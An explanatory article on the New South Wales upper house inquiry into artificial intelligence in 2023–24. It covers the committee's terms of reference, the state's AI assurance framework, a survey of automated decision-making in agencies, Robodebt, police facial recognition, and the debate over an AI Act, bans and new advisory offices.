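# The New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into artificial intelligence, 2023–24

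## What was the inquiry, and what AI policy did New South Wales already have?

The Inquiry into artificial intelligence in New South Wales was an investigation by a committee of the upper house of parliament in Australia's most populous state. It began in June 2023, seven months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The committee examined how people, businesses and public agencies in the state were using artificial intelligence (AI), and whether existing law was adequate. The inquiry ended with a report on 25 July 2024 that made 12 recommendations, and the state government responded to them in October 2024.

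By 2023 New South Wales already had an AI strategy, an ethics policy and a compulsory risk assessment for its own agencies, so the committee could examine the government's record on AI as well as the technology itself.

### What a committee of the Legislative Council can do

The party or coalition that controls the lower house, the Legislative Assembly, forms the government. The government rarely has a majority in the upper house, the Legislative Council. NSW Parliament's *Role of committees* explains that committees reflect the balance of their house, so government members usually outnumber the rest on lower house committees, while upper house committees may have more crossbenchers (members who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition).

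An upper house committee investigates and advises. It can call for written submissions from anyone, hold hearings, visit sites, and ask ministers and senior public servants to explain their decisions. Parliamentary committees can also compel witnesses to attend and answer, according to Mondaq's *What is a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales*. But a committee cannot order a department to do anything or make law, which requires a bill passed by parliament. After a committee reports, the government has three months to reply to each recommendation and must explain what action it will take, "if any", according to NSW Parliament's *Upper House Committees*. The government can reject every recommendation, but it must do so publicly.

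Portfolio Committee No. 1 – Premier and Finance conducted the AI inquiry. It is one of eight committees that each monitor a group of ministers. Under the resolution that governs them, NSW Parliament's *Portfolio Committees* (2025), each committee has three government members, two opposition members and two crossbenchers, and one of the non-government members is the chair. A committee can start its own inquiry, which parliament calls a self-reference. Any three members can force a meeting to consider a self-reference, and a majority must vote to adopt it. When all seven members are present, the three from the government cannot pass a motion alone or block one that the other four support.

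The resolution, as amended to 2025, assigns digital government to Portfolio Committee No. 8. This committee, No. 1, covers the Premier, the Treasurer, government procurement and industrial relations.

### From a lower house plan to an upper house inquiry

In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Victor Dominello, the minister for customer service and digital government in the Liberal–National coalition government, wrote to the lower house's Law and Safety Committee to ask for an AI inquiry. InnovationAus' *NSW Parliament backs artificial intelligence inquiry in 2023* reported that the committee "strongly endorsed" the request, which came weeks after the state's police had defended their use of facial recognition. The government welcomed the plan on 21 October in a statement that also appears as NSW Liberals' *NSW Government welcomes Parliamentary AI Inquiry* (2022). Dominello was concerned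 about facial recognition, biometrics for digital identity, and algorithms for data analysis. The committee was to begin the inquiry in 2023, once the new parliament had reappointed it.

ChatGPT came out less than six weeks later, and in March 2023 the coalition lost the state election to Labor. The lower house inquiry seems never to have happened. The Parliament of Australia's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit later listed state parliaments' inquiries into AI, and the only one listed for New South Wales was the upper house's.

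The committee adopted the inquiry on 27 June 2023, and the terms of reference reached the full Legislative Council the next day. According to the official record, the committee referred the inquiry to itself, though some announcements said parliament had voted to set it up. InnovationAus' *NSW Parliament launches inquiry into AI* described broad support across state politics and noted that this was the second Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI in five weeks, after a federal one on generative AI in education.

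Accounts of the motive differ. InnovationAus later described the inquiry as a response to ChatGPT. The chair, Jeremy Buckingham of the Legalise Cannabis Party, opened his *Launch of artificial intelligence (AI) inquiry* with the question "Will AI end the human race?" and cited the May 2023 statement in which industry leaders ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Intermedium's *Other government ICT and digital news* (2023) attributed the inquiry to the party's annoyance that automated moderation kept removing social media posts containing its name or its marijuana leaf logo. These explanations can all be true, and the terms of reference mention neither extinction nor content moderation.

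### What the committee set out to examine

NSW Parliament's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) sets out broad terms of reference in fourteen paragraphs. They start with the extent of AI in the state and its opportunities and risks for the community, economy, environment and government.

The terms of reference cover work in the most detail. The committee was to consider changes in earnings, job security, types of employment, employment status, working patterns and skills. Other paragraphs cover AI's effects on disadvantaged people and social cohesion, on frontline public services, and on human rights and democratic institutions.

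The committee was also to judge whether the laws on privacy, data security, surveillance, discrimination, consumer protection, intellectual property and the workplace were "fit for purpose" and effectively enforced. It was specifically directed to assess the state's AI strategy, ethics policy and assurance framework, and to compare them with what other governments were doing. Its recommendations were to address both the risks and the opportunities of AI, and to guide the government's own use of it. This was a very large brief for eight people who had many other inquiries to run.

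### The members and the timetable

Buckingham's deputy was Robert Borsak of the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers Party, which represents hunters and rural voters. Sarah Kaine, Stephen Lawrence and Cameron Murphy represented Labor, by then in government, and Jacqui Munro and Chris Rath represented the Liberals. Murphy and Munro joined in August and September 2023 as substitutes for Bob Nanva and Damien Tudehope. Abigail Boyd of the Greens took part throughout as a "participating member", which let her join without holding one of the committee's seven seats.

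| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2023 | The committee adopts the inquiry |
| 28 June 2023 | The terms of reference go to the Legislative Council, and the chair announces the inquiry |
| 20 October 2023 | Submissions close |
| 8 and 11 March 2024 | The committee holds two public hearings at Parliament House in Sydney |
| 10 April 2024 | The Department of Customer Service returns written answers and corrections to its evidence |
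| 25 July 2024 | The committee publishes its report |

The committee held two days of hearings and a private briefing, and made site visits. At the launch, Buckingham had said in a NSW Parliament media release that "failure to plan and to regulate is simply not an option". He had also promised to canvass "the top human minds in Australia and globally", for which two days of hearings was a modest amount of time.

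### Who took part

The committee received 50 submissions and one supplementary submission. The supplementary submission, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in NSW* (2023), came from the Campaign for AI Safety, a non-profit association founded in Australia that wants to halt the advance of certain AI capabilities. A second group concerned about severe risks also made a submission. *NSW AI Inquiry*, apparently a page of the advocacy organisation Good Ancestors Policy, records the group's advice that the state treat the dangers of AI as a high priority, and its fear that the prospect of economic growth might distort a government's judgement about regulation.

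The committee's hearings were to include witnesses from technology, education, human rights, business, the law, regulators and government, as well as academics and scientists, according to NSW Parliament's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence in New South Wales* (2024).

Not every participant both made a written submission and gave oral evidence. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made a submission but declined to appear, so committee members could not question it in public. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney that works on AI law and policy, gave oral evidence but is not on the list of submissions.

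The Gradient Institute, a Sydney non-profit that researches the safety and ethics of AI systems, is on neither the list of submissions nor the list of witnesses. The committee's report mentions it only once, in a list of local research institutes. The institute may still have made a submission, because the committee kept some submissions confidential and withheld some authors' names.

### AI and automated decision-making

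The state government sorts AI into four kinds, a list that the Parliament of Australia's audit committee quoted in a report. *Machine learning* is software that improves by finding patterns in data, without a programmer writing every rule. *Natural language processing* analyses text and speech, and *computer vision* analyses images, as in face recognition. *Generative AI* produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt, and ChatGPT is the usual example. The categories overlap, because ChatGPT is also a product of machine learning and processes language.

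Automated decision-making (ADM) overlaps with all of them. It is the use of a fully or partly automated system in official decisions that affect people, such as who gets a licence or who owes a fine. The system may use AI or simple if-then rules, which have existed for decades.

A simple automated system had already caused harm in New South Wales. Revenue NSW, the state's tax and fines agency, used it to recover unpaid debts between 2016 and 2019. The state's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public agencies, found this unlawful. According to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*, the system sometimes emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people with no human oversight. A policy that applies only to "AI" could miss such a system, depending on how it defines the term.

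### The state's AI policy before the inquiry

The government published its AI strategy in 2020, along with an ethics policy for its agencies. The ethics policy has five principles:

- **Community benefit:** an agency should use AI where it gives the public the best outcome.
- **Fairness:** an agency should guard against biased or poor-quality data.
- **Privacy and security:** people should be able to trust that their data is safe.
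- **Transparency:** people should be able to find out about a decision that relied on AI, and challenge it.
- **Accountability:** people and organisations remain responsible for the decision, whatever the software produced.

Officials need more than principles like these to decide whether a particular project should go ahead. The strategy had promised a panel of experts to help them, and in 2021 the government appointed its eleven members. iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members* describes the panel as the first of its kind for any government in Australia. Its work included helping to develop a way to rate a system's risk based on the data it used and the kind of decisions it would produce. The members included Edward Santow, then Australia's human rights commissioner and now co-director of the Human Technology Institute, and Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Gradient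 Institute. Simpson-Young, whose institute is missing from the inquiry's lists, had therefore helped to shape the policy the inquiry examined. Both men now sit on the state's AI Review Committee, and Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists Santow as its chair.

The rating method became the AI Assurance Framework, which has been compulsory for state agencies since March 2022 and was renamed the AI Assessment Framework in a 2024 revision. An agency with an AI project assessed the risks itself, decided how to reduce them, and rated what remained. The AI Review Committee, which the government set up in 2022, provided outside scrutiny. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's guide, *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*, a project went to the committee if its value was above $5 million or its remaining risk was "mid-range or higher". The committee could only make recommendations,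 but an agency that ignored them was supposed to record why.

After the hearings, the NSW Department of Customer Service had to clarify its evidence about the $5 million rule. Its *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) explains that projects above that sum, or with money from the state's Digital Restart Fund, went through a separate check on government technology spending. Digital NSW, the department's AI policy arm, was still working to build the AI assessment into that check. Cheaper projects and systems already running also had to go through the AI Assurance Framework, but the agency was responsible for its own assessment. It approached the AI Review Committee only if the remaining risk was mid-range or above, so a small project could avoid outside review if the agency that wanted it rated it as low-risk.

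Boyd pressed the department on this. Police officials had told her that they had not tested a facial recognition technology for bias, although American examples had shown some racial bias in it. She asked whether the police could have assessed the system themselves and ticked it off as not risky, and the department suggested that she ask the police. That may have been the correct answer under a framework that leaves responsibility with each agency, but the department in charge of AI policy did not tell parliament whether anyone outside the police had looked at the system. The Ombudsman also criticised the framework.

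The framework also covered only the state public service. Local councils could choose to use it, and it placed no duties on private companies that used AI for their own purposes.

### Which laws belong to the state

General law governed the use of AI by everyone outside the state public service, and the state cannot change much of that law. Australia's constitution gives the Commonwealth (the federal government) power over a list of subjects and leaves most of the rest to the states. If a valid state law conflicts with a valid Commonwealth law, the Commonwealth law prevails.

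The Commonwealth and New South Wales divide responsibility unevenly across the areas of law in the terms of reference. The Commonwealth controls intellectual property law, including whether AI developers may train on copyrighted work. For privacy and data security, Commonwealth law covers federal agencies and larger businesses, while state law covers state agencies, councils and public universities. Both governments prohibit discrimination. Federal and state regulators jointly enforce a single national consumer protection law. The Commonwealth sets the rules on pay and conditions for most private employees, but the state regulates workplace health and safety, employs its own public servants, and has its own law on how employers may monitor staff. Most criminal law is also state law.

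Nearly all of this law was technology-neutral, meaning that it regulates conduct or harm regardless of the tool used. Discrimination law, for example, still applies to an employer who discriminates through a hiring algorithm. New South Wales had the most freedom to regulate its own conduct, which covers a lot because the state runs the police, public hospitals, public schools and public transport. It had much less power over the companies that build AI models, most of which are overseas.

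## What did the committee hear about AI's benefits and risks, and what did it conclude?

The committee's best evidence was about the state government's own conduct. It had a survey of state agencies and councils about automated decision-making (ADM), and the experience of an Ombudsman who had already investigated an unlawful system. Its evidence on the economy was mainly forecasts. The first six of the committee's 12 recommendations are based on the evidence about benefits and risks. They include a public register of ADM systems, which Labor's Sarah Kaine added by motion, and a public education campaign, which the Liberal Jacqui Munro tried to remove.

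### Jobs, schools and copyright

The Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, forecast in 2023 that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030. That range is wide and covers the whole country, so it was a loose guide for a state government. The committee also had modelling from the state's Productivity Commission. The Campaign for AI Safety doubted the economic promises.

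Stefan Hajkowicz, a technology strategist at CSIRO, the national science agency, gave a more mixed account at the first hearing. He said Australia was becoming a "downstream user of AI built elsewhere" (NSW Legislative Council, *Report on Proceedings Before Portfolio Committee No. 1*, 8 March 2024). He thought generative AI might do to knowledge work what Uber had done to taxis. When Labor's Stephen Lawrence asked whether a graphic design firm of two or three people might disappear, Hajkowicz called this plausible, but said the firm might instead automate part of its work and find clients in America or Europe. He did not say which was more likely. His main evidence of disruption was a fall in the share prices of two stock-image companies, which is weak evidence about employment.

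Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman of the University of Sydney described a "two-lane" approach to assessment. In the first lane, students sit exams or answer questions aloud under supervision, so that the university knows the work is theirs. In the second, they may use AI openly, because the university assumes they will use it anyway. Bridgeman said that students submitted about 750,000 pieces of assessed work a year, that ChatGPT could do all of it, and that changing to the two-lane approach would take two or three years.

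Schools had less room to experiment. Amber Flohm of the NSW Teachers Federation, the union for public school teachers, pointed out that children will use whatever tool a teacher tells them to use. Public schools had banned ChatGPT, and 16 of them were trying the education department's own chatbot, NSWEduChat, in the first half of 2024. Flohm's objections were mostly about who would control the use of AI in schools. She said that until recently AI companies could sell their products directly to principals, and she wanted the department to check products centrally for privacy and fairness. The NSW Legislative Council's *Report on Proceedings Before Portfolio Committee No. 1* for 11 March 2024 also records her warning that some schools lacked the devices or internet connection to use AI at all. A national framework for AI in schools had existed since December 2023, but early results from the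 union's research with the University of Sydney suggested that teachers did not know about it.

Writers and musicians were worried about developers training AI on their work without permission or payment. Copyright is Commonwealth law, so the state could lobby on their behalf but could not legislate. Removing their work from a trained model would presumably also be difficult. Asked about the right to have personal data deleted, Paul Tyler, a privacy researcher at CSIRO, said that a large model may appear to have lost information but then reproduce it when someone "does something tricky with it". Nobody can delete the information directly from the model.

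### How much automated decision-making the state does

On the first day of hearings, Kimberlee Weatherall and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, presented the results of a study they had just published with colleagues. Nickels (2024) described the study as the first systematic attempt of its kind. The state Ombudsman had paid for it after warning in 2021 that the public could not see where agencies were automating their decisions.

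For *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (2024), Weatherall, Henman and colleagues sent surveys to state departments, agencies and councils. They also searched websites, annual reports and procurement records for words such as "algorithm" and "machine learning", read the results themselves, and interviewed public servants for five case studies.

Their definition of ADM was deliberately broad. It covered software that makes a final decision, recommends one, guides an official through the steps or gathers some of the facts. It left out weather models, internal business processes and clinical decisions in hospitals. They counted systems in use or on trial, systems that agencies planned to introduce within three years, and systems abandoned in the previous three.

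| | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies the survey covered | 206 | 128 |
| Bodies that responded | 77 | 35 |
| Bodies that reported ADM, in use or planned | 46 | 14 |
| Systems they reported | 136 | 77 |

About a third of the 136 state systems were still being planned, developed or trialled. If agencies went ahead with all of these, the number in use could grow by half within three years, although some would replace older systems.

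These figures are almost certainly too low. Only 37% of the state bodies and 27% of the councils responded. The Department of Customer Service, which was responsible for the government's AI policy, sent no consolidated response, though some of its units answered separately. Only three of the 16 rural councils replied, and none reported a system. But the researchers also searched what councils had published and found 150 possible systems at 67 councils, with at least one in every type of council, including rural ones.

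After the survey closed in October 2023, the NSW Ombudsman's office went back to agencies and published its own list, the *Compendium of ADM Systems* (2024). It drew mainly on the researchers' data but listed 275 systems in use or planned, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW public sector*, compared with 213 in the original survey. Even the larger number is imprecise, because the researchers let public servants decide what counted as one system. A large database that supports ten kinds of decision could be one entry or ten. Weatherall and colleagues called their work "a mapping, not a counting" for this reason.

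The most common technology in state agencies was structured decision-making, in which software takes an official through a fixed series of questions. It appeared in 45 of the 99 systems that agencies had classified by technology. Few of the systems that the researchers followed up were fully automated. In most cases, a person had to act before a decision took effect or could step in to change it. For example, Transport for NSW used cameras and software to detect possible driving offences, which officers reviewed before issuing a penalty.

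Some uses were more serious. Corrective Services used a partly automated decision tree to help classify prisoners, and planned to add predictive analytics. A mistake about a prisoner could endanger the public or harm the prisoner, and those affected might not know that software had contributed. There was also a plan for a tool to predict whether a child's placement in out-of-home care would last.

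### Why so much of it escaped assessment

The AI Assurance Framework was supposed to identify risks like these. Weatherall and colleagues sent more detailed questions about a smaller group of systems and received 26 responses. Only four of the systems had been through the framework. The framework was still quite new, and many of the systems may not have used AI, so the low number does not show that agencies broke the rules. Other checks were also patchy. Agencies commonly tested for accuracy, but fewer than half of the systems had any input from lawyers at the design stage.

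The lack of lawyers matters because an agency's power to make a decision usually comes from an Act of Parliament, and the Act may require an official to exercise judgement. The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, thought agencies were treating ADM as an IT project when they were changing how they used a legal power. In his *Submission to Portfolio Committee No. 1*, he advised them to put lawyers on the team from the start and, before building anything, to work out what staff would do. He said that "merely placing a human on top of a process" might not make the decision lawful.

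He also told the committee that the framework missed older systems and most ADM, partly because simple rule-based systems fell outside a policy on AI. It was also unclear which AI projects the framework covered. The NSW Ombudsman treated the $5 million threshold as one of the tests for whether the framework applied, but the Department of Customer Service later told the committee it was not. If the Ombudsman and the department responsible for the policy could read its scope so differently, other agencies probably could too. Miller could find no public information on how many agencies had completed an assessment or sent one to the AI Review Committee.

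The committee heard about a "flick the switch" problem, in which a supplier's update adds an AI feature to ordinary software that an agency has already bought and may have properly assessed. Because the agency has not started a new project, nothing prompts it to do a new assessment, and staff may begin using AI in decisions without anybody having decided that they should. A policy that relies on agencies to notice when they have an AI project cannot easily fix this. Agencies would have to reassess a system whenever its functions changed, for as long as they used it.

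### A worked example: Robodebt

The best-known failure of automated government in Australia was Robodebt, a Commonwealth scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The government used it to claim money back from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The scheme averaged a person's yearly income from tax records, as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what went wrong. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns. A woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year and earns $20,800. She then loses her job and claims the full $500 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Because she earns nothing in those fortnights, she is entitled to the full amount and owes nothing.

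Averaging gives a different answer:

- Her income of $20,800, divided by 26 fortnights, comes to $800 a fortnight.
- On an income of $800, her benefit should have fallen by $400, to $100.
- She received $500, so she appears to have been overpaid by $400 in each of 13 fortnights.
- The scheme would therefore claim a debt of $5,200.

She would then have to find old payslips to show that the debt did not exist. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the false assumption that her income was steady, and people with the most uneven incomes are often the ones who need benefits. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

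Witnesses at the inquiry disagreed about whether Robodebt was an AI failure. By most definitions it was not, because it estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26, which doesn't require AI. But Robodebt is still relevant to an inquiry into AI. Officials used a computer to apply a bad assumption to many people with too little human checking, and they could do the same with a machine learning model whose assumptions were much harder to find.

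Revenue NSW's unlawful debt recovery raised a similar problem in New South Wales. The agency automated garnishee orders, which require a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account, and changed the system several times in response to the Ombudsman's concerns and legal advice. When the Ombudsman made his submission in 2023, he was investigating whether each version used since 2016, including the current one, was lawful.

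### The case for a public register

Someone who receives an unfair decision can usually ask for a review or complain to the Ombudsman. But state agencies and councils had no specific duty to report their use of ADM, and no general law required them to tell the person affected that a decision was automated. Miller argued in the University of Sydney's *Ground breaking research informs NSW AI inquiry* (2024) that "visibility is necessary" if people are to make proper use of their rights of review. The survey had produced a useful list, but it covered ADM use at only one point in time, and most of the bodies that received the survey had not replied. FST Media reported Miller's view that voluntary reporting would not be enough to keep track of ADM in future.

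The committee adopted Kaine's motion to recommend a register of automated decision-making systems, its most direct response to the evidence about the state's own systems. A register would let journalists and lawyers find out that a system exists and give the Ombudsman a starting point. It could also help agencies learn from each other.

A register of automated decision-making (ADM) systems would have limits. An agency can only register a system that it recognises as ADM, and Weatherall and colleagues searched public documents partly to find systems that the public servants answering the survey did not see as ADM or did not know about. The "flick the switch" problem makes this worse. Agencies also cited commercial confidentiality to justify withholding some information, so an entry could be too vague to be useful. Registration would not establish whether a system works either, so Robodebt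 could have been registered.

The Ombudsman's submission contained stronger options. He had suggested in 2021 that parliament consider setting minimum standards of accuracy, requiring an independent legal audit before a system goes live, and guaranteeing access to internal review. His office could compel agencies to cooperate and could publish its findings, but he acknowledged that ombudsmen in general lacked the deep technical skills that some investigations of AI would need. He also could not investigate the police, whose conduct falls to a separate commission, so the facial recognition system that Abigail Boyd of the Greens had asked about was outside his jurisdiction.

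### Deception and the education campaign

Lawrence asked Hajkowicz how the public could learn to be more sceptical of what it sees online. He gave the example of a video of a protest at the Sydney Opera House in October 2023, which had circulated with a subtitle that police later judged wrong. Lawrence did not know whether AI had produced the subtitle.

Hajkowicz offered three remedies: public education, watermarks on AI-generated images and video, and better detection software. Watermarks were voluntary at the time, but he thought they might become mandatory for material about something like an election. He admitted that "a lot of what is gen AI created we cannot detect". If so, education matters more, since a person who wants to deceive people will not add a watermark. But people who learn that any video might be fake can also dismiss a real one, a side effect of education that the exchange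 did not address.

The committee recommended a public education campaign about AI. Munro moved to take it out of the report, and the motion failed.

### Catastrophic risk

Jeremy Buckingham, the chair, launched the inquiry by asking whether AI would end the human race. Two groups addressed this question. Good Ancestors Policy warned that people could use AI to engineer pathogens, and the Campaign for AI Safety wanted the state to place new duties on AI developers. Neither group is on the witness list, so members could not question them about these arguments at a public hearing.

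The committee did hear from Hajkowicz, who was well qualified to talk about AI policy because he had worked on Australia's national AI ethics framework. Its report records his view that fears of human extinction were unfounded. But an engineered disease could kill a great many people without coming close to causing extinction, and the state, which runs the public hospitals, would have to deal with the consequences wherever the AI model came from. Someone who rejects the extinction argument entirely could still think that GAP's concern deserves an answer.

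Some of what Hajkowicz said at the hearing supports that concern. He said a core risk for 2024 and 2025 was the arrival of "more dangerous AI with no guardrails", meaning a system like ChatGPT without the restrictions that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Someone who wanted help with a pathogen would look for such a system. When Lawrence asked about terrorism and violent extremism, Hajkowicz agreed that the risk had risen, but he went on to talk about impersonation and foreign manipulation, and added that AI cybersecurity was not a strong area of expertise for him. Biological weapons did not come up in that exchange.

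The committee received a specific warning from GAP and a proposal from the Campaign for AI Safety, while a government scientist broadly dismissed the risk of extinction but was worried about misuse. The committee set out this evidence in its report but did not address extinction risk in its own comments.

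## Did the committee want new laws or new offices to govern AI?

The committee mostly wanted new offices, and fairly modest ones, and it did not propose an AI statute. In the second half of its 12 recommendations, it asked for a regulatory gap analysis, a review of where existing law covers AI, where it needs amending and where new law is needed. It also proposed a standing parliamentary committee to follow the subject, a Chief AI Officer, and an investigation into setting up an AI office. The Liberal member Jacqui Munro had wanted stronger versions of some of these proposals, which Labor's Cameron Murphy amended.

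### Can a law define AI?

Most of the debate about legislation was over whether to follow the European Union's AI Act, which was close to final approval when the committee held its hearings. The Act bans a short list of practices and imposes duties on people who supply or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Some systems need a certificate from an outside body before anyone can sell them.

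Lyria Bennett Moses, who directs a centre on technology and law at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), thought this approach started in the wrong place. She told the second hearing, transcribed in NSW Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2024), that the EU had kept rewriting its definition of AI as the technology changed. Without its optional parts, the version current at the time depended on the word "infer", and she doubted that anyone could say whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, infer in that sense. A definition could also miss a harmful system such as Robodebt. She said that when the Commonwealth launched its AI ethics principles, the argument was that they did not cover Robodebt, which was "technically correct".

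She also expected companies to design products that fell just outside whatever definition parliament chose. Her example was a Commonwealth scheme to tax digital tapes, which made perfect copies of recordings, and pass the money to the music industry. Lawmakers had addressed tapes rather than copying itself, so the scheme did not cover later formats.

Bennett Moses preferred an approach that Switzerland was exploring, in which the government reviews the law one area at a time and changes only the parts that do not already give the right result when someone uses AI. Under discrimination law, for example, an employer may not reject an applicant because of race, but software that ranks CVs can pick up a pattern that excludes a racial group without anyone having decided to exclude it. She thought parliament would have to reword the law to catch this consistently. New South Wales was reviewing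 its Anti-Discrimination Act at the time, but the review's terms of reference did not mention machine learning.

She did accept a ban where the technology itself is the ethical problem, such as human cloning or a weapon that kills someone without a human decision. Banning such weapons would be a matter for the Commonwealth.

Aaron Lane of RMIT University in Melbourne, who called himself and his colleagues "unashamedly tech optimists", told members that "we don't need an AI Act". He particularly disliked the idea of requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a large language model, arguing that established firms would lobby to make it harder for newcomers to get one. The Business Council of Australia and the Tech Council, whose members would have to obey any new Act, also preferred technology-neutral law and opposed copying the EU.

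The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society raised the more practical objection that Australia lacks the certification bodies on which the EU's Act depends. This doubt deserves some weight because the centre wanted more regulation of government. At the first hearing, its researchers recommended Canada as a model. Canadian federal agencies assess an automated system's impact when they buy it and assign it a risk level, with more duties at higher levels. Hundreds of systems had been through the process in about three years, and Canada had revised it in 2023 to cover generative AI. New South Wales could add a similar process to its AI Assurance Framework without regulating the whole economy.

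The centre's Kimberlee Weatherall also identified a weakness in relying on existing law. She said no good legislation told agencies whether they could hand decisions to software, or how to do it well.

### The Bar Association's short list of bans

The NSW Bar Association, which represents barristers, did want an AI law, but a short one. Benjamin Kremer SC, who spoke for it, was worried about a "frontier period" in which people would misuse AI before regulation caught up. He wanted general prohibitions that applied in every industry, because separate rules for each sector might leave gaps. They would cover the sale or use of:

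- systems that manipulate or exploit people
- social scoring, which rates people and leads to different treatment
- facial or other biometric recognition in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- AI that replaces or supplements a judge's discretion

The chair, Jeremy Buckingham, pointed out that much of ordinary life relies on manipulation, including advertising and "dare I say it, politics". Kremer replied that the full draft covered only subliminal or purposely deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, with an exception for approved therapies. He admitted that this was hard to define precisely, but he expected courts to work out the new ban case by case, as they do with Australia's existing ban on "misleading or deceptive conduct" in trade.

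That answers Buckingham well but Bennett Moses only in part, because a court that can decide what counts as manipulation must still decide what counts as an AI system. A gambling app that ran on simple if-then rules might manipulate people as effectively as an AI system and escape the ban.

Kremer argued that judges are accountable because they must give reasons, and people can appeal against their decisions or complain about them. Munro raised studies suggesting that judges are harsher before lunch, and asked whether software might remove some such failings. Kremer said parliament could relax the ban if somebody tested and validated a system, but having the ban first would stop courts from trying out untested systems on real people. He knew of no Australian court where this had happened, and the only empirical work he could point to was the American news organisation ProPublica's investigation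 of sentencing.

The association had not worked out how people harmed by a banned system would get compensation. Kremer thought parliament could consider a right to sue, and perhaps even strict liability, which does not require proof of fault.

He also recommended a regulatory gap analysis, whether or not parliament accepted the bans. One possible gap was in the rules for driverless taxis, since traffic law assumes that a vehicle has a human driver.

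Stephen Blanks of the NSW Council for Civil Liberties and Brett McGrath, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, argued for a much broader law, a state human rights Act that would bind government whatever technology it used. Queensland, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory already had such Acts. Blanks also wanted a legal duty to use AI in ways that are "fair and reasonable", and remedies that individuals could pursue themselves. He called the state's $40,000 limit on compensation for privacy breaches "ridiculous". Lorraine Finlay, Australia's human rights commissioner, agreed that remedies mattered but thought they were not enough, because people often cannot see how a system has treated them.

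### Facial recognition

Abigail Boyd of the Greens raised police use of facial recognition with several panels. She said the police had generated hundreds of investigative leads with it. The police used technology from Cognitec, a company included in an American study. By her account, the study found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more likely for people of colour than for white people. The police had told her this was not a problem, because a match was never the only evidence for a charge. That reply does not cover people whom officers might approach because of a false match but never charge.

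Finlay said the Australian Human Rights Commission had called in 2021 for a moratorium on facial recognition in settings like this until the government regulated it. Blanks at first doubted that a moratorium was practical, and found it "fascinating to suggest that police should stop doing something" they already did. Before the session ended, he remembered that his own organisation had also called for a moratorium and corrected himself.

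The Bar Association's draft would probably have banned what Boyd described, though Kremer said he did not know enough about how the police used the technology. He expected exceptions, such as searching airports for a kidnapped person. He also thought the purpose mattered a great deal, and that looking for someone already wanted on an arrest warrant was quite different from recording everybody's movements and working backwards.

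Edward Santow, co-director of the Human Technology Institute, proposed prohibiting police uses where the technology is least reliable and the likely harm to human rights is greatest, while allowing others within set limits. This was probably the most workable proposal, but it needs legislation to set the limits. Weatherall had told the committee that a legal framework for biometric information was well overdue. The committee did not recommend a moratorium.

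### Can anyone explain what a model did?

Jason Potts, also of RMIT, thought some of what the lawyers wanted was impossible. He said that a trained model is an enormous table of numbers and that even its builders "will never know why it did the thing". On this view, nobody could comply with a law that requires explanations.

"Never" was too strong. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it represented "Texas" internally before answering "Austin". Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

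Santow's disagreement with Potts started from cases where the law already entitles a person to reasons for an official decision, and it did not depend on reading a model's internals. He argued that an agency using AI should have to give those reasons in plain English, and that handing over source code would defeat the purpose. But generative AI can also write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, so he argued that in unusual cases the person should be able to get technical evidence to check whether the stated reason was the real one. Santow said this would clarify existing rights without creating new ones.

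Santow's example was Trivago, a hotel comparison website that Australia's consumer regulator had taken to court. The regulator could not cross-examine an algorithm like a witness, but he said it used other methods to find out how the system was going wrong. He told the committee that if nobody can discover the basis of a high-stakes decision, the technology is not ready for that use.

José-Miguel Bello y Villarino of the ADM centre was less interested in explanations. He said travellers at an airport care more about whether a sniffer dog is reliable than why it barked. Someone who wants to appeal needs an explanation too, but he thought the main question for most systems was whether they worked. Bennett Moses made a related point about facial recognition. Testing a system on a diverse set of faces will show whether it performs equally well on different ethnic groups, which the source code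 will not. Testing would also have answered Boyd's question to the police.

Santow recommended three principles as the foundation for reform in New South Wales: testing, accountability and transparency. The Commonwealth was using the same principles for its own reforms, and Santow and his colleague Sophie Farthing had helped develop them at the Human Rights Commission. He praised the state's AI Assurance Framework, but said agencies needed better incentives and more skill to apply it conscientiously. He had observed this closely as a member of the AI Review Committee.

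### Who would do the work?

Buckingham wondered whether the state needed a new ministry to coordinate AI governance. He said he had never heard the term "digital government", although New South Wales already had a minister for it. Santow said the Department of Customer Service had taken on much of the job, and suggested better coordination between departments.

Farthing presented the Human Technology Institute's main proposal for a new body, a permanent and independent group of experts to advise the government and its regulators. She said regulators were all responding to AI in different ways while law reform went ahead separately at the federal level, and the group would help bring this work together. She saw the Commonwealth's temporary advisory group as a first step and thought a permanent one would be useful at state level too.

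Bennett Moses supported something similar, even though she opposed an AI Act. She cited the British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which hires people with science doctorates to advise members of parliament. Kayleen Manwaring, also of UNSW, pointed to Britain's competition regulator, which had recruited its own data scientists. Potts thought a ministry would be a long-term solution to an immediate problem, and wanted a quick way for departments to share what had worked and what had gone wrong.

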